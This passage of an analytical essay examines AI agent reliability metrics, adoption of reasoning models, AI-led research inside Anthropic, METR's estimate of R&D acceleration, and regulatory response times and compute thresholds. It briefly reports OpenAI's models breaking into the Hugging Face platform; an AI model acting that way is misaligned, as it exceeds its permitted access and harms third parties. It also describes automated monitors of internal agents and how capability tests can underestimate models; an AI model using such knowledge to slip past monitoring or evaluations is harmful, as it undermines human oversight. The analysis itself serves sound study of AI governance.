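A more basic problem is that an agent can score well for consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. The agent with the highest overall reliability succeeds 74.6% of the time and scores only slightly higher, at 0.83, though a user would notice a large difference between them. Agents may therefore have become more dependable even though their consistency scores stayed flat.

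The overall score is also hard to interpret. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objected that it gives consistency, robustness and predictability equal weight whatever the agent is for. The reviewer also asked whether related metrics were counting the same thing twice. The tracker's figures for the same two agents give some support to these worries:

| | Least accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
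|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Predictability accounts for more than three quarters of the difference in overall reliability. For every agent on the tracker, the predictability figure equals the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would have a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Predictability can therefore rise with accuracy even if agents get no better at predicting when they will fail, which makes reliability appear to improve more than it has. Robustness has the opposite effect, because it started so close to 1 that it could hardly improve, which holds down the average improvement.

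The sevenfold gap on GAIA also depends on the scale. The most reliable agent in the table fails about a third as often as the least accurate one (25% against 83%), and its shortfall from perfect reliability is a bit under half as large (0.13 against 0.31). Compared this way, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than a factor of seven. These figures compare two agents across both benchmarks, so they don't give a rate of progress over time.

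*Claw-Eval* (2026), a separate benchmark for agents, provides evidence of a gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably, without relying on a composite score. It ran each task three times and made some calls to simulated online services fail or respond slowly. As the rate of these faults rose from zero to 60%, the share of tasks that agents solved at least once hardly changed, but the share they solved all three times dropped sharply. At the 60% rate, Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model, solved about 77% of tasks at least once but only 56.5% all three times. The Princeton team's robustness scores may have been close to perfect partly because the faults it introduced were milder.

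### A delay or a barrier

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. By their estimate, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if it kept rising at a constant rate. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. For high-stakes work without human supervision, they would stop worrying about reliability only if accuracy reached between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there.

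METR estimates models' time horizons at two success rates, 50% and 80%. On the task suite it used before January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Thirteen months before its release, the best 50% horizon was 30 minutes. So by late 2025 the best models could complete 80% of tasks of roughly the length at which the best models about a year earlier had completed 50%.

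If both horizons keep doubling at the same pace, models will reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length a fixed time after they reach 50%. The 50% horizon is nearly 11 times as long as the 80% one, a gap of about three and a half doublings, so the delay would be two years at METR's older doubling time of seven months, or ten months at its newer one of 89 days. If the 80% horizon doubles more slowly, the delay will grow with each generation of models. The figures for a single model can't show which is happening.

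Opus 4.5's time horizons suggest that compounding errors are only part of the problem. If the model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes, but the measured figure is 27. The model evidently fails some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. A low 80% horizon doesn't necessarily mean the model is inconsistent, because it might fail the same fifth of half-hour tasks every time.

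Stricter reliability standards would take much longer to meet. Extending METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.5, an S-curve in the logarithm of task length, gives a 99% horizon of around seven seconds. This is far outside the range where the curve is trustworthy, so it is only a rough indication of how far the model is from 99% reliability on longer tasks. Raising the 99% horizon to 27 minutes would take almost eight doublings, or between two and five years at the two rates above, if the curve kept its shape. A firm that can accept one failure in five may therefore be able to use an agent years before a firm that can accept only one in a hundred.

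How much low reliability slows AI's effects depends on whether someone checks the work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can benefit from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, but an airline that lets an agent pay refunds unsupervised needs one that is right more often. Low reliability also restrains some attackers less than it restrains businesses, because an attacker who can keep trying without getting caught or losing much needs to succeed only once. Shah and colleagues' argument that severe harm requires reliable performance is stronger for plans in which one failed step gives the attacker away.

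### Whether more computation buys reliability

The arithmetic of the ten-step task shows why the slow agent that Cotra and Narayanan imagined, which checks everything repeatedly, could plausibly become reliable. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and can undo and retry any mistake it notices:

success per step = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × share of mistakes it misses)

An agent that catches none of its mistakes completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. If it catches half of them and retries those steps, it completes the task 58% of the time. If it catches nine out of ten, it succeeds about 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes. Retrying adds only modest computation, since most steps need one attempt.

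The Princeton results suggest that agents were not yet good at telling their successes from their failures. The team asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task, then calculated how often a success got a higher confidence rating than a failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent, with 80.0% accuracy, scores 0.54. On τ-bench, most models' confidence did not help identify the tasks they had got right. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their overall success rate, but deciding whether to redo a particular step requires an estimate for that step.

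These confidence ratings may underestimate what agents can do. The reviewer on PREreview pointed out that the wording of a question can change a model's stated confidence. The team also used a single software setup for each benchmark, whereas developers often add retries, fallbacks and human approval steps.

Voting is another way to use computation, and it doesn't require an agent to know when it is wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will be correct 94% of the time. But if it is right only 40% of the time, voting reduces that to 32%. This helps explain why voting among 64 answers raised o1's AIME score by only nine points. The extra attempts made it more dependable on problems it usually got right, and did little for the others. Voting is also hard to use for actions. An agent can propose five refunds and choose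 the most common amount, but it can't undo emails it has already sent to a customer.

More computation therefore makes models more reliable when a program can check the result, when attempts are easy to repeat, or when the model is already right most of the time. This has not been shown for open-ended work. On hard GAIA questions, many Claude and Gemini models took far more actions than on easy ones, and the amount of work they did varied more from run to run. The study of agents on two unpublished research questions doesn't settle whether more computation helps either, because the agents stopped well short of their budget.

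### Whether training on checkable tasks carries over

Narayanan's other test was whether skills learned on tasks with clear answers transfer to messier ones. Cotra suggested, for example, that after ten million practice runs on video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Cotra and Narayanan recognised that outsiders can hardly test this, because AI companies don't disclose what they train their models on. Narayanan mentioned experiments in which a model uses a phrasebook to learn a language known to be absent from its training data. Cotra found the one she had read unsatisfying because the model fell well short of fluency.

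Of the two Princeton benchmarks, reliability improved more on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, than on GAIA, where it has to find its way around the open web. Rewording a request also hurt performance more on GAIA. In customer service, a slightly different reading of a request still leads to one of a few possible actions, but on the web it can send the agent on an entirely different search. Both differences are what we would expect if transfer were weak. But GAIA is messy only in its surroundings, since its questions have definite answers that a computer can check. The two benchmarks also differ in many other ways, and Rabanser and colleagues do not attribute the gap to any one of them.

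Experience with agents outside benchmarks is similarly uneven. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, tried an agent from Perplexity in early 2026. It easily booked him a slot at his local recycling centre, but spent 45 minutes failing to find flight options for a business trip. At an Anthropic demonstration, he saw another agent struggle to sort data in a spreadsheet and later build a sophisticated budget model. These are only anecdotes, but in them agents handled some messy tasks and had trouble with others that seem easier.

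Narayanan thought it mattered how much harm errors cause, as well as how easy they are to check. He found research tools that write reports more useful than agents that shop, because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase and the reader can discard it. If that is right, agents may become useful for producing drafts well before people can trust them to act, even when the two jobs require similar skill.

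The most direct test so far, on the two unpublished research questions, gave evidence against transfer. The agents did the engineering themselves but fell short in their judgment about data and criticism, which is harder to reward with an automatic check than engineering.

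## How quickly reasoning models came into use

The clearest evidence of how quickly people took up reasoning models comes from ChatGPT, because its users could choose between reasoning models and ordinary ones for almost a year.

### From a menu choice to a default

Very few ChatGPT users chose reasoning models. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applies a figure of under 1% a day to users in general, but the figure, which comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, covers only people who used ChatGPT for free. In a 2025 interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan gave both of Altman's numbers, which O'Reilly records as under 1% on the free tier and under 7% among subscribers. Including subscribers changes the overall figure only slightly, since most people don't pay for ChatGPT, but even paying customers mostly ignored the reasoning models.

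OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with an automatic switcher that decides for each question whether to reason at length. Within days, Altman wrote on X that the share of free users who used reasoning each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Outsiders can't check these numbers, but we would expect a steep rise once software decides when to reason.

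Narayanan and Kapoor count this in favour of their theory of slow diffusion, since the capability was almost unused until OpenAI built a better product around it. That is a fair reading of the year before August 2025. The theory fits the days after GPT-5's release less well, because use among free users grew at least sevenfold in that time. Many of these people had not used reasoning models because they had to choose one from a menu, and a company can remove that step for everyone at once.

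Whether this counts as fast adoption depends on the effect in question. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many people use a capability, for how long and for what, and someone who gets a carefully reasoned answer about a recipe hasn't changed how they work. But failures can appear without such a change. A few million daily users are enough to expose a fault that affects one conversation in a million, long before the models visibly affect the economy. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users that August, so even 1% would be 7 million people. Two months later, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* called reasoning models "unremarkable tools used by millions daily", which is consistent with the low percentages.

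### Slow growth among firms

User counts can mislead in other ways. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram or Netflix. They consider the comparison unfair because social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix started with few films and a subscription fee. They add that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later, as if it had run out of curious early adopters. Growth then picked up again, and ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025.

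Their stronger point is that a count of users combines trivial and consequential uses. For example, the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024.

Firms have taken up AI gradually. When the US Census Bureau asked American firms the same question in November 2025 and July 2026, the share that said they used AI rose from 18% to 22%. If the share kept growing at that rate, six percentage points a year, half of firms would use AI by early 2031.

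Large firms moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Agents also seem to be used in only small parts of the firms that have them. According to Globaia, an organisation that charts AI trends, Stanford's AI Index found that deployment of agents is still in single digits across most business functions. The 40% and single-digit figures could both be right if a typical large firm uses agents in one or two departments.

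The flat profit figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the slow payoff from electric motors. Competition could also explain it, by passing the gains on to customers or cancelling them out. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gains cancel out in legal services, where each side uses AI to do more and society gains little.

### Revenue

Spending on AI has grown far faster than the number of firms using it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, and its later amendments made its accounts public. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter alone. That was about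 12 times the revenue of the same quarter in 2025, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Heavy discounts don't seem to explain the growth. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and its operating loss in the third was only about 3% of revenue, after it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that growth had slowed in the third quarter and would probably pick up again. Year-on-year growth slowed from nearly fourteenfold to twelvefold.

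OpenAI has grown more slowly from a larger base. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from over $20 billion in 2025.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in the first months of 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. Much of this acceleration may come from Anthropic's growing share of the total rather than from customers adopting AI faster. Todd puts OpenAI's usual growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If OpenAI started with 80% of the combined revenue and grew 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic started with 20% and grew tenfold, the total would grow 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even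 though neither company's growth rate had risen.

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold while the share of American firms using AI rose by four percentage points. The Census survey counts a firm once however much it uses AI, whereas revenue rises with every task. Anthropic also sells to individuals and foreign firms, and it may have taken customers from rivals, so its growth overstates the growth of the market. Even so, firms that already used AI were probably using much more of it.

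### Coding agents

Programmers have adopted agents quickly. When METR (2026) tried to compare work done with and without AI, more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang distinguished between what programmers do and what they finish. MIT Sloan summarises their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no matching increase. Another measure of activity, the number of pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit for review), about doubled in a study by He and colleagues.

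The extra code may still be useful, even though releases rose much less than coding activity. A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise the rate of releases by 30% if coding had taken up about 36% of the work behind each release. Planning, review and testing could account for the rest. The flat number of downloads is harder to explain this way. It suggests that many of the additional releases had few users, perhaps because people have only so much time for new software.

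### AI research inside Anthropic

AI companies should be considered separately because their use of AI could speed up the development of better AI. Narayanan told Cotra that if people inside these companies broadly deferred to AI, that would be strong evidence against his view.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of its own reliance on Claude. As Globaia describes it, Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, and rated each kind monthly on an Epoch AI scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person then approves the result. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026, 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. It did none of the work with full autonomy.

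Anthropic had Claude rate the tasks and compared its ratings with ratings by staff. They matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Pairs of staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so Claude was a fairly good rater by that standard. However, "AI leads" is one level above "AI collaborates", so an error of one level can move a task into or out of the 26%. Ratings that were always too high would inflate every month's figure, but they could not easily produce a rise from 1% to 26% unless the bias also grew over time.

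Epoch AI mapped 62 tasks at leading AI companies, and it calls the results best guesses. On that map, AI takes the lead in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, decide which models to release and allocate computing power. AI only helps them think about those decisions, which is not yet the deference that Narayanan described.

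However, Anthropic trusts AI with much of the work of supervising its agents. About 30,000 agents were working at once on its busiest internal platform in August 2026. One automated monitor checks every action before it happens. Another reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

### METR's test of whether progress doubled

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company must see or expect as much progress in one year as previously took two, and automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

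Anthropic then let METR examine its records from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

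METR used a method similar to the one Epoch AI used on reasoning models. It plotted Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. The slope rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so any acceleration after October 2025 was in addition to the one they brought.

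Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR thinks this lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic lagged behind its rivals in 2025 and has since caught up. But it may be too low if the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to these tests.

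Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to data from newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone with only the public models could have seen a single step, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of slope.

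METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a multiplicative scale, that would mean AI alone produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

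Less formal evidence points the same way but is hard to interpret. In polls on the company's messaging system, employees who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because staff put little effort into them and individual productivity differs from the company's. Anthropic's programmers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

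The 80% figure is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

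METR also doubted whether the August risk report had been right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner reports that the private version of Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had now met it, because of what it expected from future models.

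Nobody can yet tell whether the faster pace will lead to further acceleration. According to an analysis in the publication Scheme, cited by Globaia, a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. If one unusually large training run caused the jump, the underlying speed-up could be as low as 1.2 to 1.5 times. The public index has moved in the direction METR described. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scores 174 on the ECI, about 6 points above Epoch AI's September trend line extended to that date. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds models.

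Part of what Cotra feared has happened. Anthropic's strongest models were speeding up its research before the public could use them. But she imagined a company that neglected its products while this happened, whereas Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold.

### Where adoption was gradual

Adoption was gradual where many organisations each had to decide to use AI and then rearrange their work. Most American firms still don't use it, and the share of large users reporting profits from it has not risen. Such organisations make up most of the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has held up well for them.

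Reasoning models came into use quickly in ChatGPT, where OpenAI made the decision for everyone, and in programming, where people can test the results themselves. Programmers changed how they work within a year or two, although the amount of software they release has increased much less.

AI research is the most serious exception, since Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's work to leading a quarter of it in six months. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this is one company, that it rated itself, and that people still make the main decisions. But the delays they describe hardly apply when the people who build a model are also its first users. On 30 November Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can verify this. Even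 if Anthropic keeps to the rule, a new model could be helping to build its successor two weeks after training ends, while a hospital might need years to start using the same model.

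## Whether institutions learned fast enough

Anthropic could use a new model in its own research within weeks. Governments and evaluators are slower because they must notice what a model can do, agree on what it means and then change a rule. Institutional response time is the number of months between a capability first appearing in public and a rule or practice changing. For reasoning models, that period began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

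| Date | What changed | Months after o1-preview | Was it a response to reasoning models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | International AI Safety Report appears with a late note on o3 | 5 | Yes |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards | 8 | Partly, under a policy from 2023 |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT Agent with stricter safeguards | 10 | Partly, under a policy from 2023 |
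| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | 11 | No |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | 13 | Mostly not |
| October 2025 | International AI Safety Report gets its first interim update | 13 | Yes |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | 15 | Unclear |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU can enforce its duties with fines | 23 | No |

### Laws that were already on their way

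The EU's AI Act came into force six weeks before o1-preview was released, and it had already set the dates for its rules on general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks). The 23 months in the table therefore measure how long Europe took to get from a law to a working enforcement system, not how quickly officials in Brussels understood reasoning models.

California's legislature had also started early, passing SB 1047, a bill on advanced models, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed the narrower SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, almost 28 months after the release of o1-preview. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI.

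The EU was lenient with companies in the first year of their duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office would treat companies that had signed a voluntary code of practice as acting in good faith even if they did not yet fully comply. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine companies. According to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after these powers began.

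The Act's deadline is much later for older models. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. These include o1, o3 and R1, which hardly anyone will still be using by then.

Other parts of the law have been delayed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. The dates for general-purpose models did not change. National governments were late too. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance. Regulators can't learn from failures much faster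 than the public does if they hear of them through company blog posts. The article reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, that this was how the EU learned that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### A report that o3 overtook

The International AI Safety Report is meant to give governments a shared scientific account of AI's capabilities and risks. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel, and 96 experts contributed to the first edition. They finished writing on 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced o3 fifteen days later, before the UK government published the report.

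Bengio (2025), the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, added a note at the front saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed the risks. He also wrote that there was not yet any evidence of o3's real-world effects, or any information that could confirm or rule out major new risks.

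Forty days from announcement to official publication is fast for a document of this kind, but it meant Bengio had to rely on OpenAI's early numbers. The released o3 did not match some of them.

A full treatment did not come until October 2025, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*. They attributed the year's gains mainly to reasoning training and extra inference compute rather than to larger models, and wrote that the field was moving too fast for a single yearly publication. They published a second update in November, on how companies and governments manage risk. The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February, so governments that had expected one report a year received three in five months.

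This is a clear case of an institution changing its practice because of reasoning models. But the report recommends no policies, so it can only help governments understand the problem sooner, and they still have to decide how to act.

### Safeguards that companies had planned in advance

Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted safety policies in 2023 that described dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, which means tighter security against theft of the model and restrictions meant to stop it from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but Bengio and colleagues report that the company couldn't rule out that further testing would show it was.

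OpenAI reasoned the same way about ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It had no definitive evidence that either could help a novice create a biological weapon, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the safeguards for its "High" capability level. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model's technical knowledge reached what the company considered an early warning level.

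All of these were reasoning models, but knowledge of biology also comes from ordinary training, so reasoning training is only partly responsible for their abilities in biology. The companies responded within eight to eleven months of o1-preview because they had already decided what to do. They also judged their own models under rules they could rewrite.

### What 23 months costs

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how far models move while an institution prepares. If L is the response time and d is the time in which horizons double, then

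growth during the response = 2^(L ÷ d)

For L = 23 months, METR's older doubling time of seven months implies that time horizons grow about 10 times, from o1-preview's 22 minutes to just under four hours. The more recent estimate of four months implies growth of about 54 times, to about 20 hours. In May 2026, three months before the EU's enforcement powers began, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That was at least about 44 times o1-preview's, so the faster rate describes the period better.

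The same arithmetic shows why a one-off jump and a faster trend are different problems for a regulator. Suppose a government starts work on new rules when models reach a horizon of one hour, and needs the rules in place before models reach 16 hours, four doublings later. Suppose it then faces a second danger after another four doublings.

| | Notice before the first danger | Notice before the second danger |
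|---|---|---|
| Horizons double every 7 months | 28 months | 28 months |
| Same rate, plus one jump worth 9 months | 19 months | 28 months |
| Horizons double every 4 months | 16 months | 16 months |

In the top row, a government that needs 23 months finishes with five months to spare. A one-time jump of nine months, about the size of the step in Epoch AI's data for the first reasoning models, makes it four months late once, and after that it is on time again. With the steeper trend, it is seven months late every time unless it learns to work faster.

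These numbers measure the length of mostly software tasks, so a horizon 54 times as long doesn't make a model 54 times as dangerous. A model that can finish a 20-hour programming job may be no closer to getting hold of a pathogen. Other dangers could appear with very little growth in the horizon if a model gained the one skill an attacker lacked. The formula also ignores anything a government does before its response is complete, although European companies' legal duties began a year before the fines did.

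### Training compute as a weaker proxy

Legislators can't easily define a "dangerous model" in law, so they have used the amount of training computation as a stand-in. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes this threshold as the most concrete of several criteria for putting a model in this class. By July 2024, probably only a handful of models, including GPT-4, had crossed it.

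Reasoning models get better performance from the same training run. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a hypothetical example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. If it used 10,000 times as much computation when answering, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷. Epoch AI's central estimate for the first reasoning models was a smaller gain, equivalent to about ten times the pre-training compute, which would still raise Ord's model to the level of one trained at the threshold.

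DeepSeek's R1 is a real case. DeepSeek trained the underlying base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That amount of training compute is a third of the EU's threshold, and the reasoning training added little to it. Yet R1 scores 13.5 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4, which probably exceeded the threshold. About half of that difference is unrelated to reasoning, since DeepSeek's ordinary chat model already beat GPT-4 by 7 points. Developers had been getting better results from the same amount of compute for years, and reasoning training added a second large gain within months.

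EU law does count some of the later training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points to Recital 111 of the Act, which includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation done before deployment. (The American executive order of 2023, which used a threshold of 10²⁶, didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.) But reasoning training uses so little compute that counting it makes little difference. Under the Commission's rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reasoning training for o1 probably needed less than a fifth, so a company could have turned another firm's open model into a reasoning model without becoming responsible for it under these rules.

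The threshold does not cover inference compute. Inference compute is hard to regulate because the same model can use very different amounts from one question to the next, and anyone who downloads an open model can decide how much to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that the Act does not address inference, and that even the most detailed defence of compute thresholds that it discusses leaves enforcement there as an unsolved problem. It adds that exemptions for models used inside a company make the problem worse, which is a concern because AI developers' own research is among the most consequential uses.

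The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities when discussing the lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which the Commission uses to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission kept that threshold as the best approach for now and said it might take benchmarks into account later. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its training compute is below the 10²⁵ threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, so R1 could still be designated. The system therefore depends on officials noticing a capable model, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

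The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act gives no formula for doing so. That paper also cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. A higher threshold would exempt more of the weaker models now covered, but also more small models with strong reasoning. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference, which would have covered R1. California's SB 53 keeps 10²⁶ but explicitly counts reinforcement learning toward it, which will matter more as companies spend more on this training.

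The damage so far is limited. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their reasoning models on very large base models that probably exceed 10²⁵ operations anyway, so the threshold still identifies the leading companies. It has become worse at identifying those close behind them, and it is no longer a good guide to how capable any of the models are.

### The safety buffer

Under their safety policies, companies try to avoid the problem by testing for capabilities directly. The tests have to give warning before a model becomes dangerous, so many policies rely on what researchers call a safety buffer. Developers look for a precursor, an easier ability that a model should acquire before the dangerous one. For hacking, the precursor might be exploiting a known weakness in a practice system, and the dangerous ability might be breaking into a defended network without help. If tests don't find the precursor,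 the developer assumes it can safely keep improving the model until the next test. If they do, the developer should still have time to prepare safeguards.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, criticised this idea in the month OpenAI announced o3. They found it stated in the first safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and implied in OpenAI's. They argued that the gap between the two abilities may be smaller than developers expect, so that a model crosses it between one test and the next, or that there may be no gap, because a better way of drawing out what a model can do could improve both abilities at once.

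Institutions had an example of how much a test can underestimate a model. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time on a set of exercises in exploiting a common kind of software flaw. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave it a better software setup, without retraining it, and it succeeded 71% of the time on the first attempt and 100% of the time when allowed repeated attempts.

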